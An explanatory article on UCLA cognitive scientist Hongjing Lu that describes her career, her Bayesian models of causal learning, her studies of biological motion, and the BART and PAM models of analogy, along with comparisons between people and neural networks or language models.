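# Hongjing Lu: a cognitive scientist's work on causal learning, analogy and reasoning in language models

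## Career and collaborators

Hongjing Lu is a professor of psychology and statistics at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She builds computational models of how people see, learn causes and reason by analogy. Her work became much more widely known in 2023, when she, Taylor Webb and Keith Holyoak reported that GPT-3 solved many analogy problems about as well as college students. GPT-3 is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and nobody had trained it to solve those problems.

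In this field, an analogy compares two situations by the relations they share, even when the things in them differ. In *Have humans lost their analogical edge?*, Holyoak (2025) gives an example: blindness relates to sight much as poverty relates to wealth, since the first is the lack of the second. He holds that no living species besides humans can grasp this. Anyone who shares that view has to explain how a language model can do about as well as students on analogy problems.

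On her UCLA page, Lu begins the account of her aims with an old puzzle, which is how people often reach correct conclusions from scarce, noisy and ambiguous data. She credits "generic priors", which are tacit general assumptions about how the world works, and the way people organise what they perceive around roles, such as cause and effect or the joints of a moving body.

### From stereo cameras to psychology

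Lu trained first as an engineer. Lu (2024), in *Hongjing Lu CV*, lists a bachelor's degree (1997) and a master's (2000) in mechatronic engineering, which combines mechanics, electronics and computing, both from the Beijing Institute of Technology. Her first six papers, published between 1998 and 2000, are about stereo cameras. A stereo system works out depth by finding the same point in pictures taken from different positions, since closer points shift more from one picture to the next. Two of the papers use several camera spacings at once. The other four use fish-eye lenses, which take in a very wide view but bend the picture, so the system needs careful calibration. The hard step in any stereo system is deciding which point in one picture matches which point in the other. Lu later worked on other matching problems, first with moving dots and eventually with the elements of an analogy.

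She took an MA in cognitive psychology at UCLA in 2002, with a minor in quantitative psychology, and a PhD in 2005 under Zili Liu, who studies visual perception and joined UCLA in 2001. Liu's laboratory page lists Lu among its PhD graduates but dates the degree to 2006. *Hongjing Lu, Ph.D*, an entry in the user-edited academic genealogy Neurotree, also lists a year at Rutgers University in 2000–2001, which does not appear on her CV. With Liu and other colleagues, Lu studied how people get better at telling motions apart, and how recognising a shape changes a person's sensitivity to stereoscopic depth. The work on depth was close to the camera work, but concerned two eyes instead of two lenses.

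Lu's CV lists a postdoctoral position in UCLA's statistics department in 2006. Neurotree names Alan Yuille, who works on the mathematics of vision, as the supervisor. Consistent with this, *Modeling Causal Learning Using Bayesian Generic Priors on Generative and Preventive Powers* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2006) lists both in the statistics department and acknowledges a grant to Yuille from the W. M. Keck Foundation. *Ideal Observers for Detecting Motion* (Lu and Yuille, 2005) compared people with a theoretically ideal motion detector. It was the first of six papers that the pair published by 2010 in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

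Lu's work with Yuille was Bayesian, as much of her modelling has been since. A Bayesian model combines prior expectations with data by the rules of probability. The prior is what the model expects before it sees the data. Bayes' rule joins the two:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

H is a hypothesis and D is the data. P(H) is the prior, P(D | H) is the probability of seeing those data if the hypothesis is true, and P(H | D) is the revised belief. Suppose a learner thinks it 20 per cent likely that a new allergy pill causes headaches, and then sees results that are four times as probable if the pill causes headaches as if it does not. The prior odds were 1 to 4, and multiplying them by four gives even odds, so the learner should now think it 50 per cent likely. Someone with a different prior could reach a different conclusion from the same results. A modeller therefore has to find out what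 priors people hold to predict what they will conclude, and Lu tried to do that in her early papers on causes.

Lu was an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong in 2007 and returned to UCLA in 2008 as a visiting assistant professor. She was appointed jointly in psychology and statistics there, as assistant professor in 2009, associate professor in 2013 and full professor in 2017, a post she still holds according to her lab's page at UCLA. Lu, Yuille, Mimi Liljeholm, Patricia Cheng and Holyoak wrote papers together about causal learning in 2006, 2007 and 2008, and Lu's listed affiliation changed with her moves. It is UCLA Statistics on the 2006 paper, Hong Kong on the one by Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2007), and UCLA Psychology on the long journal article by Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008), *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*.

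### The partnership with Keith Holyoak

Keith Holyoak, whose name comes last on those three papers, is the person with whom Lu has worked longest on reasoning. He is a cognitive psychologist at UCLA and a poet. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Analogy and the Roots of Creative Intelligence*, he has worked on analogy for half a century. UCLA Reasoning Lab's *Keith Holyoak* lists his books on the subject, from *Mental Leaps* (1995) to *The Human Edge* (2025).

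In the early 1980s Holyoak and Mary Gick published what became the standard laboratory example of analogy, using a puzzle known as the radiation problem. A doctor has a patient with a tumour and cannot operate. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. Participants had to work out how the doctor could destroy the tumour and spare the healthy tissue.

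Before seeing the puzzle, some people read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined. Small groups can pass safely, but a whole army would set off the mines. The general splits the army and sends a small group down each road so that they all arrive together. The doctor can do the same by aiming several weak rays from different directions so that their strength combines at the tumour.

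An analogy relates a familiar situation, the source (here the fortress), to a new one, the target (the tumour). Mapping means deciding which element of the source corresponds to which element of the target. Here the fortress corresponds to the tumour, the army to the rays, and the roads to the directions from which the rays can come. The army and the rays correspond, though they have nothing in common as objects, because each is a force that can overcome something at the centre but cannot safely travel there in one piece. The reasoner can then carry over the idea that the target still lacks, which is to divide the force.

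People find this harder than it looks. Many who have just read the story about the general do not think to use it until somebody suggests it, although they manage well enough after the hint. Noticing that an old situation is relevant is therefore a separate difficulty from working out the mapping. A computer model of analogy has a further problem, since it needs a description of the relations before it can compare them, and a person or another system has to supply that description.

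Lu and Holyoak worked together on other subjects before analogy. In 2006 they published two joint papers, the causal-learning paper with Yuille and one with Robert Morrison and John Hummel on gamma-band synchronisation (a fast rhythm of brain activity) and how people tell shapes apart. In 2010 they and H. S. Lee, as equal contributors, published an article that combined analogical inference with Bayesian models of causes. The radiation problem also involves both subjects, because the doctor borrows a claim about what will cause what from the general. BART (Bayesian Analogy with Relational Transformations), a model that learns relations from examples, followed in 2012, and PAM (Probabilistic Analogical Mapping), which maps whole networks of concepts, followed in 2022.

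Holyoak co-authored 22 of the 85 journal papers listed on Lu's CV as of June 2024. Lu is first author of the 2008 causal article and of the papers that introduced BART and PAM. Lu is listed last on the GPT-3 paper, which in psychology usually marks the senior author.

Lu has also shared several grants with her collaborators. The US Office of Naval Research funded a project on analogy from 2008 to 2012, with Holyoak in charge and Lu as co-investigator. In 2010 Lu also won a one-year UCLA grant of her own to study how abstract semantic relations are learned, which is the problem BART addresses. In 2018 Lu and Holyoak received a Google faculty award for work on relational reasoning and creativity. That year the National Science Foundation (NSF) also began funding them and Yuille for a project called "Achieving analogical reasoning via human and machine learning". This was five years before the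 GPT-3 study, so the comparison with machines was well under way when language models became good enough to test. Silvia Bunge and David Kraemer joined the collaboration under a further NSF grant, from 2020 to 2023, to study how the brain represents abstract concepts.

### Honours and the other half of the research

Much of Lu's CV concerns vision. In 2009 the NSF gave Lu a CAREER award, its grant for promising junior faculty, which funded five years of computational research on biological motion, the movement of living bodies. Experimenters often show this movement as a few moving dots at the joints. Three more NSF grants followed, on biological motion, the understanding of actions, and how people perceive physical and social events. The last was due to end in March 2025.

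In 2014 the journal *Attention, Perception, & Psychophysics* gave a best-paper award to Lu and Alan Lee's paper on motion aftereffects, the illusory movement people see after staring at real movement. In 2017 the Cognitive Science Society gave its computational modelling prize for perception and action to work from Lu's group on recognising human interactions in aerial video.

Lu became a Fellow of the Association for Psychological Science in 2019 and of the Cognitive Science Society in 2024. The Cognitive Science Society's governing board elects fellows for research of sustained excellence and impact, according to the society's *Society Fellows*, which also lists Holyoak. Lu served on the editorial board of *Psychological Review*, one of the main journals for psychological theory, from 2015 to 2021 and became an associate editor in 2023. The journal published the causal-learning model, BART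 and PAM.

### The lab

Lu runs the Computational Vision and Learning Lab at UCLA. UCLA's *Highlighting Faculty Member Hongjing Lu* describes how the lab's members test people's behaviour, scan brains with functional MRI and build models whose predictions they use to design the next experiment. Some of the lab's motion studies compare people with and without autism. Students and postdocs have tended to work on either vision or learning, though several have worked on both.

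Yujia Peng, now an assistant professor at Peking University, worked with Lu mostly on body movement. They studied how people use cause and effect to understand actions, such as when one person's movement follows from another's. They also examined how neural networks built to recognise actions process the same dot displays that psychologists show people.

James Kubricht studied intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects and liquids will behave. In one project, he and Lu investigated whether people predict how a thick liquid will pour by using something like a rough mental simulation. He also returned to the difficulty in Gick and Holyoak's experiment in two papers with Lu and Holyoak, examining what helps people use an analogy without a hint and why some people do so more readily than others. He went on to GE Research.

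Nicholas Ichien is the former student most closely tied to the analogy models. He co-authored the paper that introduced PAM and led a 2020 inventory of verbal analogy problems for other researchers to use. He has also worked with Lu on how people judge whether two relations are alike. *Analogy and the Generation of Ideas*, a review by Holyoak, Ichien and Lu, connects this research to creativity and presents evidence that people form new ideas partly by completing a half-specified analogy. Ichien is now a postdoc at UCLA.

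Shuhao Fu extended this approach to vision. In 2022 Fu, Holyoak and Lu applied probabilistic mapping to three-dimensional objects, matching parts of shapes instead of words. A larger study of visual analogy followed in *Nature Communications* in 2023, with Fu and Taylor Webb as joint first authors. Fu has since become a postdoc at the Santa Fe Institute.

Webb earned degrees in neuroscience and music composition before completing a Princeton doctorate on attention and awareness in 2018 under Michael Graziano. He then spent a year with Jonathan Cohen, also at Princeton, where he turned to neural networks that could learn abstract rules. From 2019 to 2024 he was a postdoc at UCLA, advised by Holyoak, Lu and the consciousness researcher Hakwan Lau. He brought experience of building neural networks for reasoning to the GPT-3 study, on which he was first author, and his co-authors Holyoak and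 Lu had spent years modelling the same kind of reasoning in people.

After UCLA, Webb worked at Microsoft Research. He then announced that he would open a lab in summer 2025 at the University of Montreal and Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute (Webb, 2025). He is now an assistant professor at the university and an associate academic member of Mila (Mila, *Taylor Webb*).

The current group is more mixed. Hunter Priniski, a postdoc, and Bryce Linford, a doctoral student, study how people in social networks influence one another and come to share stories. Andrea Kang, a doctoral student in statistics with earlier degrees in cognitive science and machine learning, is interested in how far machine learning can handle cognitive processes. Another student, Esther Goldberg, works with function vectors, which are patterns of activity inside a language model that represent a task. Researchers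 can insert these patterns to make the model perform that task.

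## Causal learning, body movement and early comparisons with machines

On her UCLA page, Lu asks how an intelligent system can cope with learning from poor data. Part of her answer is the generic prior, a general assumption that people bring to what they learn. The idea came from research on vision, where people seem to assume that things move slowly and smoothly, which explains a range of visual illusions. In their 2008 article, Lu and colleagues proposed that people also expect causes to be few and strong.

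### The 2008 model

A researcher might want to know whether a mineral in an allergy medicine causes headaches. Some patients get headaches for other reasons, such as noise or hot weather. The model combines all these other causes into one background cause, which is always present. The mineral is the candidate cause. Each cause has a causal strength, the probability that it produces (or prevents) the effect when acting alone. The background's strength is w₀ and the mineral's is w₁.

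If the mineral can only produce headaches, the chance that a patient who takes it has one is:

P(headache | mineral) = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

The last term removes the overlap, since a headache that both causes would have produced counts only once. With both strengths at 0.5, the chance is 0.75. If the mineral can only prevent headaches, the background has to produce one and the mineral has to fail to stop it:

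P(headache | mineral) = w₀(1 − w₁)

Both formulas come from a 1997 theory by Patricia Cheng, which assumes that the two causes act independently. Rearranging them gives the strength of the mineral:

- if it produces headaches, w₁ = (rate with mineral − rate without) / (1 − rate without)
- if it prevents them, w₁ = (rate without mineral − rate with) / rate without

An older rule used only the difference between the two rates. Cheng's version divides that difference by the largest value it could have had. If 12 of 16 patients would have had headaches anyway, only the other four could show that the mineral causes headaches.

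These formulas give one best estimate and take no account of how few patients there were. A Bayesian model instead considers every possible pair of strengths. It weights each pair by how well it accounts for the counts and by its prior probability, and then averages. A flat prior treats all pairs as equally likely beforehand, as Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum had done in an influential 2005 model. Lu and colleagues replaced it with a "sparse and strong" prior. For a cause that may produce the effect, the prior is proportional to:

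e^(−α[w₀ + (1 − w₁)]) + e^(−α[(1 − w₀) + w₁])

This is highest where the candidate does everything and the background nothing, and where the background does everything and the candidate nothing. For a cause that may prevent the effect, it is proportional to:

e^(−α[(1 − w₀) + (1 − w₁)]) + e^(−α[(1 − w₀) + w₁])

Here the background is strong at both peaks, because otherwise there would be nothing to prevent. The candidate prevents the effect completely at one peak and does nothing at the other. The number α sets how strongly the learner holds these expectations. Lu and colleagues fixed it at 5, and setting it to 0 gives the flat prior.

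If 12 of 16 patients have headaches without the mineral and all 16 have them with it, Cheng's formula gives 0.25 / 0.25, a strength of 1. Averaging over all the possibilities with a flat prior gives about 0.76, because 16 patients are too few to rule out a weaker effect. The generic prior lowers the estimate to about 0.55. Headaches were already common, so the background looks like the one strong cause and less is attributed to the mineral.

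In the reverse case, 4 of 16 patients have headaches without the mineral and none have them with it. The flat prior again gives 0.76, but the generic prior gives about 0.87, because no other preventive cause competes with the mineral. The generic prior therefore implies that people will judge a cause that prevents headaches to be stronger than one that produces them, given equivalent evidence.

Lu and colleagues justified the prior for few, strong causes by arguing that people have limited mental capacity and learn a few informative causes more easily than many weak ones. They did not claim that causes in the world really are few and strong. With enough data, the prior stops mattering.

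### How well the model fitted

Seventy-four UCLA undergraduates looked at pictures of DNA strands, some exposed to a protein and some not, with a gene either on or off. Some students imagined 100 new strands with the gene off and estimated in how many the protein would turn it on. Others estimated in how many the protein would turn it off. Many earlier studies had used vaguer questions, but these were about the protein's effect by itself, which is how the theory defines causal strength.

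The model's accuracy came mostly from Cheng's way of combining causes. With it, predictions correlated 0.98 with the students' average ratings under either prior, compared with about 0.77 for models that added the strengths together. The flat prior had a slightly smaller average error.

In these ratings, the evidence for the generic prior comes from the difference between causes that produce an effect and causes that prevent it. Students rated preventers about six points higher than producers on the 100-point scale, whereas a flat prior predicts no difference. Across conditions, the differences correlated 0.80 with the model's predictions. The model also predicted higher ratings for weak producers when the effect never otherwise occurs, but this difference did not reliably appear. In headache judgements that *Bayesian Models of Judgments of Causal Strength* (Lu, Yuille and colleagues, 2007)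 had analysed earlier, the correlation for the differences was only 0.41. In 114 conditions from older experiments, the flat prior fitted a little better, at 0.96 against 0.94. Lu and colleagues attribute some of this to unclear questions in those experiments, which is plausible, but the evidence from strength ratings remains rather thin.

Lu and colleagues found more support by asking people what they expected before seeing any data. Volunteers read about a medicine that might produce, or might prevent, an invented condition called malosis, then guessed how many of 100 people already had it. The average guess was 7.9 when the medicine might produce malosis and 22.4 when it might prevent it, as the model implies. The volunteers may simply have known that researchers don't test preventive drugs against conditions that hardly anyone has. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and considered such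 knowledge consistent with their prior.

The prior made a much larger difference when people judged whether a cause had any effect at all. Across 30 conditions, the model's correlation with their confidence was 0.92, compared with 0.70 with flat priors. But for these judgements Lu and colleagues had added a preference for strong candidates and tuned its weight on the same data. With that preference alone, the correlation was 0.90.

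A new experiment with 107 students then kept the weight unchanged. When none of eight patients had headaches without a medicine and all eight had them with it, students' average confidence in a link was 85 out of 100. The flat-prior model predicted less than 50. Students were also more confident after seeing 16 patients and a strong effect than after seeing 128 patients and a weaker one. These results are some of the best evidence in the article that people can learn a strong cause from very little data.

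Yeung and Griffiths (2015), in *Identifying expectations about the strength of causal relationships*, challenged the other half of the proposal, that people expect causes to be few. They tried to measure the prior people have instead of proposing one and testing it. Each of 432 participants saw data about a gene and a protein and estimated the two strengths. A computer used those estimates to generate the next set of data, and the process continued for 12 rounds. If people reason in a Bayesian way, the starting data gradually lose their influence and the estimates come to reflect what people expected before seeing any data.

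The protein's estimated strength settled at around 80 out of 100, whatever its starting value and whether the protein turned genes on or off. People expected a strong candidate cause whether or not the background cause was also strong, which is hard to reconcile with a prior in which a strong background makes a strong candidate less likely. Yeung and Griffiths also found that a model using the measured priors compared favourably with the others on a larger set of judgements.

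Their estimates of the background causes had not settled by the last round, so these estimates measured expectations about the candidate cause better than expectations about the two together. Lu's group also had its own evidence for sparseness. In *Generic priors yield competition between independently-occurring causes* (2013), Powell, Merrick and colleagues, including Lu and Holyoak, studied more than the simple case of one candidate and a background, and reported that causes compete even when they occur independently. On balance, the claim that people expect causes to be strong has held up better than the claim that they expect them to be sparse.

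### Cause and effect in a walking body

When people watch someone walk, they see the limbs' movements causing the body to travel. Michael Jackson's moonwalk is startling because his legs seem to walk forwards while his body glides back. In *Causal Action*, Peng, Thurman and Lu (2017) tested whether people expect the limb movements to come before the body's travel.

Peng and colleagues recruited 109 people online and paid each a dollar for about eight minutes' work. The videos showed a walker made only of dots, moving over an uneven surface with invisible steps. The researchers took a recording of a real walker and separated the movement of the limbs from the horizontal and vertical travel of the whole body, so they could shift one in time against the other. In some videos, the body rose half a second or a full second before or after the limbs made the step. Two other versions, one in perfect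 time and one 8.33 seconds out, showed people the two ends of the scale.

Each participant rated 24 videos from 1 (unnatural) to 5 (natural). Peng and colleagues excluded nine people who failed both attention checks and five who gave every video the same rating, which left 95 participants.

On a five-point scale of naturalness, videos in perfect time averaged 3.82 and those 8.33 seconds out of sync averaged 2.29. Between these, longer delays looked less natural. For delays of the same length, people found the walker more natural when the body moved after the limbs than when it moved before them (p = 0.004). This difference was small, and it was about the same at half a second and at one second.

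Familiarity alone does not easily explain this. In ordinary walking the limbs and body move almost together, so people have little experience of a one-second gap in either direction. If they were only comparing the video with what they usually see, both delays should have looked equally wrong.

Peng and colleagues then separated the cause and the effect on the screen. Twenty students watched a stick figure walking on the spot while a dot, which they took to be a GPS signal, traced the body's position. They said that the dot and the limbs matched on 50 per cent of trials when the dot lagged one second behind, and on 33 per cent when it ran one second ahead. Whether the dot lagged or led made no reliable difference at the shortest gap, 0.02 seconds, or the longest, 1.5 seconds, probably because people could not see the short gap and took the long one to mean that the recordings did not belong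 together.

A later study from Lu's group, *Perception of Continuous Movements from Causal Actions*, found that an expected cause can also change how smooth a movement looks. Participants watched someone get ready to catch a ball. They were more likely to see the catcher's movement as continuous when the catcher faced the right way than when a mirror image made the scene meaningless, even when the frames were far apart in time.

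### Image networks and virtual locks

By 2018 Lu was also testing whether machines relied on the same kinds of structure as people. Baker, Lu, Erlikhman and Kellman studied convolutional networks, then the standard neural networks for recognising images. The paper's title, as listed on Lu's CV, gives the finding: *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. Global shape is the form of the whole object, as opposed to local features such as a short stretch of edge. A network could therefore name an object correctly without recognising it the way a person does. The same four authors returned to local features and global shape in 2020. Their 2018 result applies to the networks of that time, and by itself is weak evidence about the very different systems that now handle images.

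The other comparison that year, *Human Causal Transfer* (Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues, 2018), studied causal learning with a virtual escape room in which a robot arm moves levers to unlock a door. Only three or four of the seven levers did anything. Each attempt allowed three moves, two on levers and one on the door, and players had 30 attempts to find every combination that worked.

The working levers followed one of two hidden patterns. In a common-cause lock, one lever had to move first and freed several others, any of which would then unlock the door. In a common-effect lock, any of several levers could free one final lever. A player who understood the pattern could use it in the next room, where the levers were in different places.

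The experiment had 240 students in six groups of 40. Two groups solved five rooms with four working levers each. The other four groups trained on six rooms with three working levers each, then moved to a room with four that followed either the same pattern or the other one. For both patterns, students whose training matched the final room solved it in fewer attempts than students whose training did not. This shows that they carried something abstract from room to room, but the difference could have come from the matching training helping, the mismatched training hurting, or both.

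Edmonds and colleagues gave the same problem to a deep reinforcement-learning agent, a neural network that learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Agents of this type had become famous for playing Atari games. The researchers tried several reward schemes, including bonuses for new solutions and penalties for pushing levers that would not move, but the agent did not learn the causal pattern the rooms shared.

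Lu and several of the same researchers next tried to build in some of what it lacked. In *Theory-based Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Ma and colleagues (2019) gave an agent two general theories to start from, one of which was that related tasks share an abstract structure. This approach resembles the 2008 model, in which the learner also begins with a general assumption about causes.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later used the lock test on four language models. Lu was not an author, but Yixin Zhu and Song-Chun Zhu, who had worked with her on the 2018 study, were. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the same annual conference as the 2018 study.

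The models did well when the room was described in text. Gemini-3-Flash found all three solutions every time, in an average of 9 attempts. Of the students, 65 per cent had succeeded, and the students' average had been about 21 attempts. Adding pictures raised GPT-5.2's average from about 16 attempts to 24.

Xiang and colleagues then gave each model a written list of the solutions to an earlier room with the same pattern. They used the 2018 data for people.

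| | Average attempts without earlier room | Average attempts after earlier room(s) | Reliable improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20.7 | 13.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | No |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | No |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | No |

The students needed 5.0 attempts on average to find their first solution, down from 9.0. None of the models found its first solution reliably faster. Gemini and DeepSeek improved only on their second solution, after they had found one combination in the new room. Xiang and colleagues called the gap qualitative and concluded that people can apply an abstract causal pattern at once, whereas a model must first connect it to the particular levers in the room.

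That conclusion looks too strong. The students had worked through six rooms themselves, so they had practised the task as well as learned the pattern, while the models had only read a list. Gemini's first solution took 4.75 attempts without any help, slightly fewer than the students needed after training, which left it less room to improve. Xiang and colleagues also took the models' uneven results on the two patterns as a sign that they lacked a truly abstract idea of cause, since people, they said, showed no such unevenness. Yet in 2018 the students had needed more attempts for common-effect locks by their fifth room, and again in the transfer test. The four models are also no longer the newest. The study does establish that a model could beat students at finding the rule in one room and still gain less than they did when it met the rule again.

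### People and robots learning each other's goals

Four years after the lock study, Lu worked with some of the same colleagues on machines that cooperate with people. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, describes a person and a team of robots learning about each other while they work on a task together. The robots have to work out what the person cares about, and the person has to understand what the robots are trying to do. Lu was seventh of the nine authors, Edmonds was fourth, and Luyao Yuan was first.

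## Models of how people learn relations and draw analogies

In most earlier computer models of analogy, researchers supplied the relations by hand, for example that planets revolve around the sun and electrons revolve around the nucleus. A researcher who describes both sides of the analogy can easily make them match too well, for instance by using the same word for a relation on each side.

People are rarely told the relation in an analogy such as "hot is to cold as love is to hate". The psychologist Charles Spearman explained in 1923 that they have to work out how the first two terms are related before they can look for the same relation elsewhere. Lu and Holyoak wanted to know how people acquire relations such as "opposite of", and whether a program could learn them from examples.

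### BART: learning relations from word pairs

The first version of BART (2012) learned only comparisons such as "larger" and "smarter". *Emergence of analogy from relation learning* (Lu, Wu and Holyoak, 2019) extended it to 79 more abstract relations, including opposites, synonyms and category membership.

This version starts from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. A program called Word2vec had learned them from Google News articles by predicting which words appear near each other. Each word has 300 numbers, so a pair has 600, none of which labels a relation. The simplest way to get a relation from them is to subtract one word's list from the other's. The difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", but the method becomes unreliable when the words are less alike.

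The same relation can show up in different numbers. Love and hate differ in the numbers related to emotion, and rich and poor in those related to money, so a learner that always used the same numbers would miss that both pairs are opposites. BART therefore sorts the differences between the two words by size and adds a second copy of both words' lists of numbers in that order. This lines up the biggest differences across pairs, whatever they concern, and gives each pair 1,200 numbers in total.

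BART then keeps the differences that best separate examples of a relation from other pairs, about 127 out of 600 on average, and learns how much weight to give each of the numbers involved. The probability that a pair has relation R is:

P(R | f, w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·f))

Here f is the list of selected numbers, w is the list of weights, and w·f is the sum of each number times its weight. A large positive sum gives a probability near 1 and a large negative sum gives one near 0. Because there are few examples, BART uses Bayesian inference to average over possible sets of weights, as the 2008 causal model did. BART's prior gives the two words opposite weights, which favors relations that depend on a contrast between them.

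The training pairs came from an inventory of 3,215 word pairs sorted into the 79 relations. For each relation, BART received 20 of the best examples and between 64 and 74 pairs that illustrated other kinds of relation. After training, it can represent any pair of words as a relation vector, a list of 79 probabilities, one for each relation. The vector for love and hate can therefore represent both that they are opposites and that they are both emotions.

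BART solves an analogy by measuring the angle between two relation vectors. A smaller angle means the relations are more alike. Lu and colleagues tested this on 80 problems, such as whether "insect : bee" goes better with "fish : halibut" or "fish : water". BART had not seen 94 per cent of the word pairs in the test before. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

| | Average accuracy | Range across four kinds of relation |
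|---|---|---|
| 57 people recruited online | 0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| BART | 0.84 | 0.70–0.95 |
| Subtracting word vectors | 0.69 | 0.55–0.80 |

People and BART had matching averages, but people did about equally well on every kind of relation, while BART was weaker on opposites. Lu and colleagues thought this might be because BART learned each relation separately, whereas children learn at school that a word's opposite cannot also be its synonym.

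They also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Performance on the analogies fell by 9 per cent without the sorted copies, which are the more novel idea, and by roughly 20 per cent without the Bayesian step, which makes careful use of a few examples.

People had also rated how good an example of its relation each pair was. BART's probabilities correlated 0.81 with those ratings, compared with 0.34 for subtraction. This is weaker evidence than the analogy problems because the test included the 20 best examples of each relation, which BART had trained on. A model could do well just by giving high probabilities to the pairs from its training.

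BART can also reverse a relation without more training. It correctly matched "blindness : sight" with "poverty : money", but failed when both pairs were reversed. It solved the reversed version after Lu and colleagues swapped the weights for the first and second words, which gave BART the reverse of each relation.

### PAM: mapping several concepts at once

The layout of a four-word analogy shows which words correspond, so it requires no mapping. Stories and scientific analogies don't have that layout, so people have to work out which parts correspond. *Probabilistic Analogical Mapping With Semantic Relation Networks* (Lu, Ichien and Holyoak, 2022) introduced PAM, a model that finds these correspondences.

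PAM turns each side of the analogy into a network. The nodes are concepts, each with its word vector, and the links between them carry relation vectors from BART. For PAM, Lu and colleagues trained BART on 135 relations and added their reverses, making 270. They also gave BART a way to estimate each word's role, such as category or member.

PAM then looks for the mapping that makes this total as large as possible:

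Σ m(i,i′) m(j,j′) S(A_ij, A_i′j′) + α Σ m(i,i′) S(A_ii, A_i′i′) + (1/β) Σ m(i,i′) log m(i,i′)

Here i and j are concepts in the source, and i′ and j′ are concepts in the target. The probability that i corresponds to i′ is m(i,i′). A_ij is the relation vector on the link from i to j, A_ii is the word vector of i, and S measures how similar two vectors are.

The first term rewards mappings that match similar relations. The second rewards matching concepts that are similar in themselves, and α sets its weight. The last term is zero when every match is certain and negative otherwise, so it favours definite answers. The probabilities for each concept must add up to 1.

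Suppose the source is "weapon : gun : rifle" and the target words are "mammal", "dog" and "beagle". Weapon and gun could match mammal and dog, but they could equally match dog and beagle, since both pairs go from a broader category to a narrower one. Some invented numbers can show how PAM chooses. Two links have a similarity of 0.7 if both go from broad to narrow or both go from narrow to broad, and 0.1 if they go in opposite directions. Each mapping involves six comparisons, because three pairs of concepts each have a link in both directions. α is 0.1, and the similarities between the matched words add up to 0.9 or 1.2.

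| Weapon, gun and rifle map to | Relations | Concepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| mammal, dog, beagle | 6 × 0.7 = 4.2 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 4.29 |
| mammal, beagle, dog | 4 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.0 | 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 | 3.12 |
| dog, beagle, mammal | 2 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1.89 |

The last part of the formula is zero here because every match is certain. Only the first mapping gets the direction of every link right, so it is the best one, even though no single link could determine that.

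Three concepts can be mapped to three others in only six ways, but ten can be mapped to ten others in 3.6 million. PAM avoids checking every mapping. It starts by treating all matches as equally likely, then repeatedly strengthens those that fit best with the others, for 500 rounds. Lu and Yuille had used a variant of the algorithm on a matching problem in vision in 2005. PAM also gives more weight to distinctive relations, which resemble few of those on the other side of the analogy.

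Lu and colleagues gave problems like this one to about 1,300 people online. People placed all three words correctly 74 per cent of the time, and PAM did so 83 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search that used the same relation vectors but treated every relation equally scored 69 per cent. Lu and colleagues had chosen the value of α that gave PAM the highest accuracy on these problems, so its advantage over people is not very impressive. PAM's errors are more informative, because it did worst in positions that people also found hard: the middle word of category triplets and the first word of triplets such as "fin : fish : ocean".

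PAM also did well on a set of 20 longer analogies, including one between the solar system and the atom, which Turney had compiled for *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine* (2008). Each analogy involved matching two lists of five to nine words. PAM got 85 per cent of the matches right, and people got 88 per cent. Turney's own program, which finds relations by searching a large collection of text, got 92 per cent. PAM still scored 77 per cent when it compared only the words' meanings and not their relations, so BART's relations added a useful but fairly small improvement.

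The story of the general and the fortress exposed a clearer weakness. PAM found all seven of the main correspondences with the radiation problem, but it also matched the dictator, the landmines and the roads to more or less arbitrary things, because it has to match every concept to something. Software picked out most of the keywords, but the researchers helped by changing "general" to "commander", to avoid confusion with the word's other meaning, and by adding the links "commander controls army" and "doctor uses rays" themselves. One of the seven correspondences matched the verbs in those two links, "controls" and "uses".

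PAM may help explain why people often fail to think of the fortress story without a hint. In a 1987 experiment by Mark Keane, 88 per cent of people who had read a story about a surgeon recalled it when they met the radiation problem days later, but only 12 per cent of those who had read about a general did. Once reminded, both groups used their story equally well. PAM mapped both stories correctly, but gave the surgeon story an overall similarity score of 2.22 and the general story 1.67. If people tend to recall stories with high scores, they will seldom think of the general story, even if it maps well.

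### Analogies between pictures

PAM's formula needs a vector for each node and each link, and these vectors can come from pictures instead of words. Webb, Fu, Bihl, Holyoak and Lu extended the method to pictures in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping* (2022), which *Nature Communications* published the following year. "Zero-shot" means that the model solves a type of problem without training on it.

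Most neural networks for visual analogy at the time were trained on thousands of examples of the same puzzles they would be tested on. *Two Computational Approaches to Visual Analogy* (Ichien, Liu and colleagues, 2023, with Lu as the last of six authors) compared that approach with a more general one. Each problem showed a car and a part of it, such as the door and window of a saloon, then a different car. The task was to choose the corresponding part of the second car from four pictures.

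Two of the models, a Siamese Network and a Relation Network, were trained on 27,000 analogies of this kind. The third, the part-based comparison model (PCM), was not trained on any analogies. It learned to label a car's parts and identify its type from 30,000 pictures. It described each picture by 18 numbers, 13 for how much of the picture each part took up and five for the type of car. To solve an analogy, it subtracted the numbers for the whole car from those for the part and chose the answer whose difference was most similar.

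| | Training | Accuracy (guessing = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 79 people | One practice problem, without cars | 0.61 |
| PCM | Labelled pictures of cars | 0.61 |
| Relation Network | Car analogies | 0.56 |
| Siamese Network | Car analogies | 0.38 |

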